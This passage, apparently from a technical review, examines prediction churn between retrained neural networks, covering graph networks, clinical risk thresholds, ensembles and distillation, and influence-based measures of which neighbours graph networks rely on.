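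Churn was mostly between 3% and 4%, and about 10% in the worst cases. Wrong predictions changed 3 to 16 times as often as correct ones, depending on the graph. On the Computers graph, when one GCN misclassified a node, another GCN predicted a different class a third of the time.

These churn rates are low compared with the error rates. Churn here ranges from 11% of the error (GCN on Pubmed) to 55% (GCN on Computers), whereas it was at least 63% in the image experiments of Bhojanapalli and colleagues and of Summers and Dinneen. Most errors therefore recur from run to run, and the networks are far from calibrated across runs. One possible reason is that all runs train on the same few labels (only 20 nodes per class on several of the graphs), so an unrepresentative selection would bias them all in the same way. Klabunde and Lemmerich did not test this.

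GATs had more churn than GCNs on six of the seven graphs. This fits the idea that learning the weights on neighbours lets runs differ more, but Computers is an exception and the difference on Photo is tiny.

### Central and peripheral nodes

Klabunde and Lemmerich described each node's position with three measures. PageRank, which Google originally used to rank web pages, is high for nodes with many neighbours, especially if those neighbours have few other connections. In its usual form, the PageRank $r_i$ of node $i$ in a graph of $N$ nodes is

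$$r_i = \frac{0.15}{N} + 0.85 \sum_{j} \frac{r_j}{k_j},$$

where the sum runs over the neighbours of $i$, and $k_j$ is the number of neighbours of $j$. Each node thus divides its own score equally among its neighbours.

The $k$-core of a graph is what remains after repeatedly removing nodes with fewer than $k$ edges until every remaining node has at least $k$. A node's core number is the highest $k$ for which it is in the $k$-core, and it measures how deeply the node sits in a dense part of the graph. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are joined by an edge.

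For example, take a triangle of nodes A, B and C, with a fourth node D attached only to A. D has core number 1 and the other three have core number 2. Only one of the three pairs of A's neighbours is joined (B and C), so A's clustering coefficient is 1/3. For B and C it is 1. A node can also score high on one measure and low on the others. A hub with a hundred neighbours that have no other edges has a high PageRank but a core number of 1 and a clustering coefficient of 0.

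For each measure, Klabunde and Lemmerich sorted the nodes into seven equal-sized groups. Churn fell as PageRank rose on every graph except Pubmed, though by very different amounts. On all seven graphs, churn was highest in the group with the lowest core numbers and lowest in the group with the highest core numbers, with no clear trend in between.

Churn tended to be high among nodes with the lowest clustering coefficients, but there was no other consistent pattern. Churn fell as clustering increased on WikiCS and CS, but on Physics and Computers it was highest at both ends of the range. On Pubmed and CiteSeer, more than 65% of nodes have a clustering coefficient of zero, so the nodes could not be divided into equal-sized groups by this measure.

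### How much accuracy explains

The networks also classified central nodes more accurately, and Klabunde and Lemmerich attribute much of the difference in churn to this. In many cases, normalised churn and churn among wrong predictions alone were about the same in all seven groups. Churn also varied widely between classes, but the differences were smaller on these two measures, and rare classes were no less stable than common ones.

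Differences in accuracy alone can produce such differences in churn. Suppose that 30% of one run's wrong predictions change in a second run, half of them to the correct class. In a group of central nodes with 5% error, these changes make up 1.5% of all predictions, and 0.75% go from wrong to right. If the two runs are equally accurate, another 0.75% must go from right to wrong, which brings churn to 2.25%. In a group of peripheral nodes with 20% error, the same calculation gives 6% plus 3%, or 9%. Churn is four times as high in the peripheral group, although the same share of wrong predictions changes in both groups.

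This accounts for the numbers but doesn't identify a cause. A node with few neighbours gives the network little information, which could make its prediction both less accurate and less stable. If so, adjusting for accuracy would remove part of the effect under study. The adjustment also requires labels. Someone classifying unlabelled nodes can't tell which predictions are wrong but can see which nodes are peripheral, so position is still a useful warning sign.

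*Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias* (2024) suggests that whether noise explains the instability of peripheral nodes depends on how the network combines neighbours. With a plain average, the representations of nodes with few neighbours often had a larger variance than those of well-connected nodes, since an average over two neighbours varies more than an average over fifty. With weights of $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, which GCNs use, they often had a smaller variance.

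The GCN weights may also make predictions less stable for nodes with few neighbours. The sum for node $i$ has $d_i$ terms, each with a factor of $1/\sqrt{d_i}$, so its size tends to grow with $\sqrt{d_i}$. Nodes with few neighbours would then get smaller vectors and smaller gaps between their class scores, and a small gap is easier to reverse. Klabunde and Lemmerich did not examine this effect. They also did not examine whether stability depends on how mixed the classes among a node's neighbours are, which is plausible.

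### Network design and the amount of training data

Klabunde and Lemmerich varied one setting at a time to see what else affects churn. To test the effect of training data, they trained 42,000 models, using ten different selections of labelled nodes for each graph. The table gives the results for GCNs.

| Setting | Effect on churn | Relation to error |
|---|---|---|
| More labelled nodes (1% to 60% of the graph) | Falls, except on Pubmed | Error falls too |
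| Wider hidden layer (8 to 256 numbers per node) | Falls | Churn falls even where error does not |
| More layers (2 to 6) | Rises | Error rises too, sometimes much less than churn |
| High dropout | Rises on six of seven graphs | Churn does not follow error |
| Strong L2 regularisation | Falls on five of seven graphs | Churn can fall while error stays about the same |

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's inputs and hidden activities at each training step, and L2 regularisation penalises large weights. Both are common ways to stop a network from memorising its training data, but they had opposite effects on churn. The effect of dropout was small in absolute terms, and depth mattered more. On Physics, churn rose almost fourfold with additional layers although accuracy fell little, and the hidden layers of deeper networks also differed more between runs.

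Accuracy can't fully explain these results. If two designs make the same number of errors on the same nodes but differ in churn, the difference must come from the designs or how they were trained.

Klabunde and Lemmerich then combined the most stable settings: a width of 256, two layers, little dropout, some L2 regularisation, and gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The combination reduced churn on six of the seven graphs for GCNs and on five for GATs, though it did not always reduce error. They had chosen the settings on the same graphs, so the benefit on a new graph could be smaller. Pubmed behaved differently throughout, and they found no single property of the graph that explained why.

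Larger vectors reduce churn with some methods but not all. In *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026) tested five methods that learn a vector for each node and then pass it to a separate classifier. They used vectors of 4 to 4,096 numbers and trained each combination of method and size 30 times per graph. Churn generally fell with size for three methods. For the other two, GraphSAGE and VERSE, it fell at first and then tended to rise again. After normalisation for error, only one method still showed even a partial trend. Much of the apparent benefit of larger vectors therefore came from better accuracy. In Klabunde and Lemmerich's experiments, by contrast, greater width also reduced normalised churn.

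### Patients near a decision threshold

Miller and Blume studied treatment decisions made at a fixed risk threshold. They used simulated patients, so they knew each patient's true risk. Each patient had five recorded variables, two of them pure noise. They trained logistic regression models and two neural networks on 500 or 5,000 patients, 100 times each, and set the threshold at about 53%. The smaller network had 281 parameters and the larger had 33,841, but all models had an average accuracy between 72% and 75%.

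The table gives flip rates for training sets of 500 patients. "New data" means each run used a fresh training set, and "new seed" means the data stayed the same.

| True risk | Logistic regression, new data | Larger network, new data | Larger network, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 30–40% | 2.6% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| 40–50% | 30.4% | 39.8% | 6.2% |
| 50–60% | 31.3% | 40.4% | 8.3% |
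| 60–70% | 3.1% | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| 70–80% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |

A flip rate of 40% is close to the maximum of about 50%. It means that roughly 28 of 100 runs would lead to treatment for a given patient and 72 would not, or the reverse. Hardly any decisions changed for patients whose true risk was below 20% or above 80%.

The pattern follows from two quantities: how far a patient's typical risk estimate lies from the threshold, and how widely the estimates spread across runs. If the estimates follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that a run puts the patient above the threshold $\tau$ is

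$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - \tau}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{flip rate} \approx 2p(1-p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, the larger network's estimates spanned 49 percentage points with new data and 14 with new seeds, counting the middle 95% of runs. These ranges correspond to standard deviations of about 12.5 and 3.5 points. For a patient with a mean estimate of 45%, the formula then gives flip rates of 39% and 2%. The first is close to the average in the table. The second is lower than the 6.2% in the table, at least partly because the group also includes patients closer to the threshold.

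With 500 training patients, the range from different seeds was less than a third as wide as the range from new data, so Miller and Blume overstate the effect of seeds when they describe the two as comparable. Their description is fairer with 5,000 patients, where the ranges were 9 points from seeds and 15 from new data. More data made the models less sensitive to which patients they had learned from, but much of the variation from seeds remained.

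The training method can cause instability even in a very simple model, so the difference in stability between logistic regression and neural networks may not be due to capacity (how many different patterns a model can fit) alone. Logistic regression has a single best solution, and with a deterministic solver the seed made no difference. But when Miller and Blume fitted the same model by stochastic gradient descent, which takes random batches, decisions flipped in 13.4% of pairs of runs with 5,000 patients and a true risk of 50% to 60%, compared with 11.1% for the larger neural network. Presumably each run stopped near the best solution without quite reaching it.

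The second part of the study used records from GUSTO-I, a clinical trial of heart attack patients, of whom 7% died within 30 days. The neural network's estimates varied most for high-risk patients, but the decision threshold was about 7%, so most of this variation did not affect decisions. A patient whose estimate moves between 30% and 50% is above that threshold in every run. If the threshold were 40%, the decision for the same patient would vary between runs.

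Choices other than the seed and sample also affect a patient's estimate. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) found in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* that models for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a deep vein) performed similarly overall, but their predictions for individual patients varied widely.

### Whether disagreement between seeds predicts later changes

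A developer could identify unstable inputs in advance if the same inputs are unstable under different kinds of change. Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested whether they are on three tasks: predicting whether a person earns over $50,000 (Adult), whether a customer defaults on a loan (Credit) and whether a lender grants a loan (HMDA). They trained a small neural network with five seeds and flagged every test input on which the five models disagreed. Then they updated the training data and counted how many of the changed predictions were for flagged inputs.

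| Data set | Flagged inputs | Changed after small update | Share of these that were flagged | Changed after large update | Share of these that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.7% | 2.8% | 73% | 5.8% | 58% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 2.9% | 85% | 5.0% | 47% |
| HMDA | 2.1% | 0.7% | 78% | 4.2% | 68% |

The small update increased the training data from 95% of the full set to all of it, and the large update doubled the training data. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would catch about 5% of the changes, so disagreement between seeds is a strong signal of which predictions will change. But it misses about half of the changes after a large update to the Credit data.

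Watson-Daniels and colleagues do not report how many flagged inputs kept their class, but the averages allow a rough estimate. On Adult, 73% of 2.8% is about 2.0% of all inputs, so about 43% of the flagged inputs changed class after the small update. The share was 47% for Credit and 26% for HMDA. Most warnings were false alarms for that update, although the same inputs might change in the next one. The 68% for HMDA needs some caution, because 2.1% of inputs cannot contain more than half of a group that makes up 4.2%. The averages may come from runs that varied considerably.

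Adding a few training examples also changes the course of training, much as a new seed does. Part of the overlap may therefore come from the same sensitivity to small changes, as well as from anything the models learn from the new examples. This would explain why the overlap was smaller after the large update, when the models had more to learn from the new data.

Five runs is a small number, and more runs would flag additional inputs. Varying the training data as well as the seed should also help find them, judging by the results of *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*.

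### Input, difficulty or model

Some evidence from images suggests that instability is a property of the input. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how early in its layers a network settles on a class. At each layer, they classified an image according to the 30 training images with the most similar representations. The image's prediction depth is the first layer from which this classification keeps matching the network's final answer. They trained 25 copies of an 18-layer ResNet on each data set and found that an image's prediction depth in one copy predicted how consistently the other 24 classified it. The copies rarely disagreed on images with a low prediction depth.

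Consistent predictions were not always correct. For some images, predictions settled early on a wrong class, and network after network made the same mistake. On the graphs, too, most errors recurred between runs, even though wrong predictions were more often unstable than correct ones.

In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 13 variants of an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet that differed in, for example, starting weights, data order, optimiser and architecture. All 13 classified 48.2% of the images correctly, and all 13 got 14.3% wrong, though not necessarily with the same wrong class. The networks therefore differed in whether they were right only on the other 37.5%. When Meding and colleagues removed the images that were easy or impossible for all networks, agreement about the rest often fell close to chance. Some drop was inevitable because the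 removed images were cases of agreement, but it did not have to be that large. This suggests that networks can differ only on certain images, determined largely by the images themselves, and that the network and its training determine which of those it gets right.

Which inputs are unstable also depends on the type of model. Watson-Daniels and colleagues repeated their experiment with a network designed to be less confident about inputs far from its training data. HMDA was the dataset on which the ordinary network had its fewest unstable predictions (2.1%) and the alternative had its most (14%). The alternative's uncertainty estimates helped identify its own unstable predictions but were a poor guide to those of the ordinary network.

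Difficulty is the best single explanation for unstable predictions if it means closeness to a decision boundary for a given kind of model, rather than a high error rate. This distance matters no more than the variation between runs, which depends on the model's design, the training method and the amount of data. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, similarly conclude from earlier work that predictions are more likely to stay the same across models if they both lie far from the boundary and withstand small changes to the input. A single network's confidence captures only part of this. For molecules, Prastalo and Jablonka found that disagreement with one extra model was a better guide than that confidence to which predictions would change.

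## Data with redundant features: a theory of why networks learn different things

A photograph of a car usually shows wheels, headlights and windows, so one network could rely on the wheels and another on the headlights, and both would classify the car correctly. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) built a mathematical theory on this idea to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks (an ensemble) improves accuracy even when the networks differ only in their random seeds.

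In this theory, data is multi-view if most inputs carry several features that are each enough to identify the class, while a few inputs carry only one. In the simplest example, there are two classes with two features each. Of the images in a class, 80% show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. Every image also contains a faint trace of a feature from the other class, as when a car's headlight looks a little like a cat's eye.

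### Why training stops after one feature

Each training image changes the weights in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network currently gives to the correct class. With ten classes, an untrained network has a $p$ of about 0.1, so $1 - p$ is about 0.9. Once $p$ reaches 0.99, $1 - p$ is only 0.01 and the image has almost no further effect.

Suppose a network learns to recognise wheels first. It soon assigns a high probability of "car" to the 90% of car images that show wheels. Most of these images also show headlights, but their loss is already close to zero, so they contribute little to further learning. Only the 10% that show headlights without wheels still have a large effect on training. In the theory, these images are too few for the network to learn headlights from, so it memorises their random noise instead. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training images but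 90% on new ones, because the memorised noise doesn't recur in new images.

The argument requires the training set to contain only a small number of single-feature images. In the main version of the theory, a training set with $k$ classes contains about $k^{1.2}$ of them, or $k^{0.2}$ per class. For 1,000 classes, that is about four per class, and roughly two of the four lack the feature that the network has learned. If there were many more of these images, the network would probably learn both features.

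### Why the starting weights choose the feature

A hidden neuron responds to a feature according to the overlap $a$ between its weights and the pattern that makes up the feature. Random starting weights give every neuron a small overlap with each feature. Allen-Zhu and Li use a smoothed version of the ReLU, a common activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. For small positive inputs, their version rises with the fourth power of the input, so its slope rises with the cube. Since the slope sets the speed of learning, the overlap grows early in training roughly as

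$$\frac{da}{dt} = S a^3, \qquad a(t) = \frac{a_0}{\sqrt{1 - 2 S a_0^2 t}},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting overlap and $S$ measures how strongly the feature appears in the training images. Growth is slow at first and becomes very fast near the time $1/(2 S a_0^2)$. It slows down again once the neuron leaves the curved part of the activation function and the network fits the images.

If wheels and headlights are equally strong but the overlap with wheels starts 10% larger, the overlap with headlights has grown only 2.4-fold by the time the overlap with wheels becomes large. The network then fits most car images by their wheels and stops learning about headlights. Each class has many neurons, so which feature the network learns depends on the largest starting overlap that any of them has with each feature.

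A stronger feature has an advantage but does not always win. $S$ rises with the fourth power of a feature's strength, so if wheels are consistently 10% stronger in the images, headlights still win when their starting overlap is more than 21% larger. The proof relies on the curved activation function. An ordinary ReLU has a constant slope for positive inputs and would not give the leading feature the same advantage in such a shallow network.

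### What the theorems prove

The theorems apply to a two-layer network trained on artificial images, each made of $k^2$ patches, and they require a large number of classes. Each class has two features, whose patterns do not overlap with each other or with those of other classes. The features appear in a few patches, and the other patches contain noise and faint traces of features. All labels are correct, and a small share $\mu$ of the images carries only one feature at full strength. Every training step uses the whole training set, so the starting weights are the only source of randomness.

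Under these assumptions, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the following holds with high probability:

| Model | Error on new images |
|---|---|
| Single network | 0.49$\mu$ to 0.51$\mu$ |
| Average of several independently trained networks | at most 0.001$\mu$ |
| New network trained to match that average | at most 0.001$\mu$ |
| Single network trained further to match a second one | at most 0.26$\mu$ |

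A single network learns only one of the two features for almost every class, so it gets about half of the single-feature images wrong. Averaging several networks works because each feature has been learned by at least one of them.

The last row is also based on the assumption that the two features of each class are about equally strong. Two networks then learn the same feature for about half of the classes. Together they learn three quarters of all features, which leaves a quarter of the single-feature images unrecognised.

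The theory also implies that churn lies between 0.5$\mu$ and 0.75$\mu$, or 1 to 1.5 times the error rate. In classes where the networks learned different features, exactly one of them is right on each single-feature image. In the other classes, both are right on half of these images and both are wrong on the rest, where they may or may not predict the same wrong class. Churn for the CIFAR networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues is near the lower end of this range. On ImageNet, churn was only about two thirds of the error, so many of the shared errors must have a cause other than a feature that one network happened to miss.

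### Low churn between networks that share no feature

An extreme case shows how little churn can reveal about the features networks learn. Suppose a task has ten classes, each with its own feature A and feature B. Network 1 has learned only the A features, and network 2 only the B features. Both features appear in 90% of the inputs, only A in 5%, and only B in 5%. When an input lacks the feature a network has learned, that network picks one of the ten classes at random.

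| Features in the input | Share of inputs | Network 1 | Network 2 | Chance of different classes | Contribution to churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | right | right | 0% | 0% |
| Only A | 5% | right | guesses | 90% | 4.5% |
| Only B | 5% | guesses | right | 90% | 4.5% |

Churn is only 9%, although the two networks have no feature in common. Both are 95.5% accurate and their errors never coincide, so 9% is the maximum churn at this accuracy, and normalised churn is 1. Someone who computed normalised churn would at least notice that the networks fail on different inputs.

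That clue disappears as single-feature inputs become rarer. If their share is $s$, churn is $0.9s$. At $s = 1\%$, churn is 0.9% and both networks are 99.55% accurate. At $s = 0$, both are always right, churn is zero and normalised churn is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. The networks' features are as disjoint as before, but no comparison of predicted classes on such data could distinguish them from two identical networks.

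A shift in the data can expose the difference. If new inputs lack feature A, network 1's accuracy falls to 10% while network 2's stays at 100%, and churn rises from zero to 90%. But the shift has to affect a feature on which the networks differ. Removing a feature that neither network uses would leave churn at zero.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes a test of this kind. The training images were collages of a handwritten digit from MNIST and a photograph from CIFAR, and either part was enough to predict the class. In each of two test sets, one part matched the class and the other came from a random class. Networks with ordinary ReLUs relied mostly on the digit. Two networks that both rely on the digit would tend to agree even when it is misleading. Low churn after a shift that separates the features is therefore better evidence of shared features than low churn on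 ordinary data.

High churn on unfamiliar data is harder to interpret. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), four small networks trained independently on MNIST disagreed substantially in a comparison covering ordinary, shifted and entirely unfamiliar images. They may have used different features, but networks that use the same features can also learn different decision boundaries where they have no training data.

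### Experiments with ensembles and distillation

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the theory's predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained ten networks of each design and averaged their outputs. They also trained the sum of several copies as one large network. Finally, they used distillation, which trains a new network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of an existing model (the teacher). The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-100. In each network's name, the first number is the depth and the second, if there is one, is how many times wider the network is than usual.

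| Network | Single | Average of ten | Copies trained as one | Student of the average | Student of one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 81.8% | 83.8% | 83.6% |

Averaging raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Size alone does not explain the gain, because copies trained together did little better than a single network, or worse. Memory limits restricted the joint training of ResNet-28-10 to four copies. According to the theory, joint training helps little because the first feature learned fits the images for all the copies.

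The students' results show that a single network can learn much of what the ensemble has learned. In the theory, this is possible because images contain faint traces of other classes. If a car image contains a trace of a cat feature, an ensemble that has learned both cat features gives "cat" a slightly higher score, whereas a network that never learned that feature does not. To match the ensemble's scores, the student has to learn the missing feature, even if it already classifies every training image correctly.

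Another experiment tested whether students distilled from the same ensemble resemble each other. Averaging ten ResNet-28-2 students raised accuracy by 1.5 points, from 78.9% to 80.4%, compared with a gain of 4.7 points from averaging ordinary networks. Distillation evidently removed much of the variety among the networks, though the theory predicts it would remove nearly all of it.

Averaging also failed to help on synthetic data drawn from Gaussian distributions, even though accuracy varied more between runs there than on CIFAR. So variation between runs is not enough to make an ensemble better. The data must also have a suitable structure, which may be redundant features.

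To look for redundancy, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the early layers of a trained ResNet-28-4 and used their 64 output channels as the input for new networks. Single networks reached 79.1% accuracy with all 64 channels and 76.9% with only eight. Averages of eight networks hardly changed with fewer channels (82.6% against 82.2%). The channels clearly contain overlapping information. However, the early layers had already processed the whole image, so the result doesn't show that the photographs themselves have separate features like wheels and headlights, or that independently trained networks learn different ones. Heat maps of ten networks highlighted different parts of some car images, but a few pictures can't show how common this is.

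### When the data choose the feature

Some later theoretical work assumes the multi-view structure. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) extends the analysis to three-layer networks, and *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) applies the idea to training on deliberately altered inputs. Neither extension by itself shows that real images satisfy the assumptions.

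The most doubtful assumption is that the features of a class are about equally easy to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested ensembles on data that met this assumption and data that did not. On artificial data with several equally simple features, ensembles improved accuracy, as the theory predicts. On a second data set, one feature was simpler than the rest but less reliable. Every network relied on it alone and misclassified the same inputs, so averaging did not help. Similarly, ordinary networks trained on the collages of digits and photographs relied mostly on the digit.

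More recent studies also find that the data largely determine which feature networks learn. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks classifying coloured digits learned colour first. Colour accounted for much of the variation between images but matched the class only 90% of the time. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks relied on a few coarse patterns across seeds, even though fine patterns predicted the class better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that networks move from simple to complex features only when there is enough data to justify the added complexity. If so, two networks trained on the same data should usually learn the same feature, and the starting weights would matter mainly when features are closely matched.

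Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, compared the theory with what real networks learn. They trained twenty 18-layer ResNets, each on a random selection of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They defined each network's internal features as the 50 main directions in which the activity of its last hidden layer varied. They treated strongly correlated directions in different networks as the same feature, which reduced the 1,000 directions to 680 features.

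Internal features that appeared in many images also appeared in many networks. The networks trained on 45,000 images had learned "nearly the same top features", while less accurate networks trained on 10,000 images were less alike. Networks with more internal features in common also tended to make more of the same mistakes. The networks agreed most on images with few internal features, which directly contradicts the theory that predictions are most reliable for images with all the features of their class.

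This evidence is limited because the networks differed in their training images as well as their seeds, and because the count of 680 depends on the correlation threshold for a match. The directions also did not correspond to recognisable things such as wheels. Two networks could have similar directions in the last layer but derive them from different parts of the image.

Jiang, Baek and Kolter propose a different model, in which typical inputs carry a few common features and unusual ones carry many rare features. A network is more likely to learn features that occur more often. Their simulations start from a two-class setting in which a network learns 7 of the 20 common features of a class and 3 of the 180 rare ones. Two networks then share on average $7 \cdot 7 / 20 = 2.45$ common features, about a third of those each has learned, and almost no rare ones. A typical input carries five common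 features, and a network has a 92% chance of recognising at least one of them. The numbers are illustrative, but in this model too, two networks can agree on most typical inputs even though most of their learned features differ.

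## Graph networks that agree on a node but rely on different neighbours

If data has redundant features, two retrained networks may agree on most inputs and still have learned different features. Graphs are convenient for studying this because each neighbour of a node is a separate input, and one can estimate how much it contributes to the prediction. In *Distilling Influences to Mitigate Prediction Churn in Graph Neural Networks*, Roth and Liebig (2023) compared these contributions between graph networks that differed only in their starting weights. They concluded that the networks relied on different neighbours even at nodes where they predicted the same class.

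### From gradients to Influence Difference

Their measure, Influence Difference, starts from the gradients of the logits, the raw class scores that go into the softmax. The gradient of a logit with respect to one number in the input is the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes slightly. Let $z_{ia}$ be the logit of node $i$ for class $a$, and $x_{jb}$ the $b$-th number in the input of node $j$. The influence score of $j$ on $i$ adds up the absolute gradients over all classes and all input numbers:

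$$I(i,j) = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} \left| \frac{\partial z_{ia}}{\partial x_{jb}} \right|.$$

Xu, Li and colleagues introduced a score of this kind in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (2018) to study how much of the surrounding graph affects a node's representation.

The next step divides each neighbour's score by the total for all neighbours of the node, which gives its share of the influence:

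$$I_i(j) = \frac{I(i,j)}{\sum_{k} I(i,k)}.$$

The shares of a node's neighbours add up to one. Doubling all of a network's logits would double its influence scores but leave the shares unchanged.

Finally, Roth and Liebig compare the shares in two networks $f$ and $g$. For each neighbour, they divide the difference between its two shares by the average of the two, and then take the mean over neighbours and nodes:

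$$\text{ID}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[\frac{|I_i^f(j) - I_i^g(j)|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(I_i^f(j) + I_i^g(j)\right)}\right].$$

For example, take a document with three neighbours:

| Neighbour | Score in $f$ | Share in $f$ | Score in $g$ | Share in $g$ | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60% | 4 | 20% | 100% |
| B | 3 | 30% | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| C | 1 | 10% | 4 | 20% | 67% |

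The Influence Difference for this document is the average of the last column, 78%. Equal shares give 0%. The maximum is 200%, because the difference between two shares cannot exceed their sum, which is twice their average. A neighbour reaches the maximum only if it has no influence in one of the networks.

In their experiments, Roth and Liebig calculate Influence Difference using only direct neighbours. Their networks have three layers, so a prediction also depends on the node's own data and on nodes two and three edges away. Influence Difference doesn't measure whether two networks differ in how much they use these other inputs.

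### The same prediction from opposite weights

Roth and Liebig prove that zero churn does not imply a low Influence Difference (their Proposition 1). In the proof, every node has two neighbours with identical inputs. Suppose network $f$ gives the first neighbour a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1, while $g$ does the reverse. If both neighbours have the input $x$, then $f$ computes $0.9x + 0.1x$ and $g$ computes $0.1x + 0.9x$. Both sums equal $x$, so the networks make the same prediction. The relative difference, however, is the same large number for each neighbour:

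$$\frac{|0.9 - 0.1|}{\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 + 0.1)} = 1.6 = 160\%.$$

The paper's appendix gives a result twice as high, because its formula contains a factor of 0.25 where the definition requires 0.5. It also gives the value as greater than 2, which is impossible under the definition. The mistake doesn't affect the proposition. As the smaller weight approaches zero, the correct value approaches 200%.

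The proof works for functions in general, but a single GCN or GAT layer could not behave this way. A GCN's fixed weights are the same in $f$ and $g$, and a GAT gives equal weights to two neighbours with identical vectors. More realistically, a biology paper might have one neighbour that mentions "genome" and another that mentions "protein". Two GATs could give more weight to different neighbours and still both predict biology.

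Influence Difference also treats each neighbour as one feature, so it doesn't show which of the neighbour's content a network uses. In the proof, both neighbours contain the same information, so $f$ and $g$ use the same content from different places. Networks can also use different content from the same neighbours. Suppose two networks give both neighbours equal shares, but one responds to the word "genome" and the other to "protein". The influence score adds up the gradients over all words, so the Influence Difference is zero.

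### Three hypotheses and the measurements

Roth and Liebig test three hypotheses, which they call axioms: that churn results from networks using different features, that stable and unstable nodes have a similar Influence Difference, and that stable nodes have more redundant features.

They cannot observe redundancy directly, so they estimate it from the classes of a node's neighbours. If $D_i(y)$ is the share of node $i$'s neighbours that belong to class $y$, the entropy of the neighbours' labels is

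$$H(i) = -\sum_{y} D_i(y) \log D_i(y).$$

Entropy is 0 if all neighbours belong to one class, 0.69 if they are split evenly between two, and 1.39 if split evenly among four. Roth and Liebig interpret low entropy as redundancy, since a network could then classify the node from any of several neighbours.

Roth and Liebig trained five graph attention networks on each of six data sets and compared them in pairs. A node's stability is 1 if the two networks predict the same class for it and 0 if they don't. Klabunde and Lemmerich had already used five of the data sets. The sixth, PPI, consists of graphs of interacting proteins. For PPI, Roth and Liebig give no correlations, and they report the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, instead of accuracy.

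| Graph | Accuracy or F1 | Churn | Influence Difference | Its correlation with stability | Correlation of label entropy with stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 57.8% | 32.2% | 48.8% | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Photo | 79.0% | 26.3% | 98.8% | 0.03 | −0.26 |
| WikiCS | 77.2% | 19.3% | 75.7% | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| Computers | 65.2% | 46.3% | 104.9% | 0.05 | −0.17 |
| Physics | 86.9% | 13.3% | 75.5% | −0.03 | −0.28 |
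| PPI | 84.3% | 10.5% | 76.6% | – | – |

A relative difference of 49% means that a neighbour's share is 1.6 times as large in one network as in the other. At 105%, it is 3.2 times as large. Roth and Liebig conclude from these values that the networks base their predictions on different features.

Influence Difference had almost no correlation with stability, as predicted. Entropy correlated negatively with stability on all five graphs, so nodes with mixed neighbours tended to be less stable, but the relationship was weak. The strongest correlation, −0.28 on Physics, accounts for about 8% of the variance in stability, and the correlation on CiteSeer accounts for less than 0.5%.

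Roth and Liebig also repeated the measurements with GCNs:

| Graph | Accuracy or F1 | Churn | Influence Difference | Its correlation with stability | Correlation of label entropy with stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 54.3% | 32.2% | 47.8% | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Photo | 56.5% | 59.0% | 55.6% | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| WikiCS | 71.1% | 29.7% | 21.7% | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Computers | 47.0% | 71.4% | 64.6% | 0.00 | −0.03 |
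| Physics | 90.0% | 13.6% | 29.1% | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| PPI | 72.0% | 10.7% | 19.2% | – | – |

The churn on CiteSeer and its standard deviation of 3.9 points are the same in both tables, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

Influence Difference was lower for GCNs than for GATs on every data set, and much lower on most. A theorem by Xu and colleagues helps explain this. It assumes that the GCN takes plain averages over neighbours and that every path through the network is active with the same probability. The expected influence on a node is then distributed like the endpoint of a random walk that starts there and, at each step, is equally likely to stay put or to move to any given neighbour. In the earlier example of a triangle A, B, C with a fourth node D attached to A, a two-step walk from D ends at D or A with probability 3/8 each and at B or C with probability 1/8 each. These would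 be the expected influence shares for D in a two-layer network, whatever the seed. Trained GCNs satisfy the equal-probability assumption only roughly, so their influence shares can still differ somewhat between runs.

### Whether different neighbours cause churn

Influence differs between runs, but the measurements don't show that this difference causes churn. The two tables suggest that the link is weak. GATs and GCNs had nearly the same churn on PPI and Physics, but Influence Difference was four times as high for GATs on PPI and 2.6 times as high on Physics. On Photo, WikiCS and Computers, GCNs had more churn than GATs but a lower Influence Difference. GCNs were also less accurate on these three graphs, so their predictions could differ on more nodes. Much of their churn probably came from something other than the weights on neighbours.

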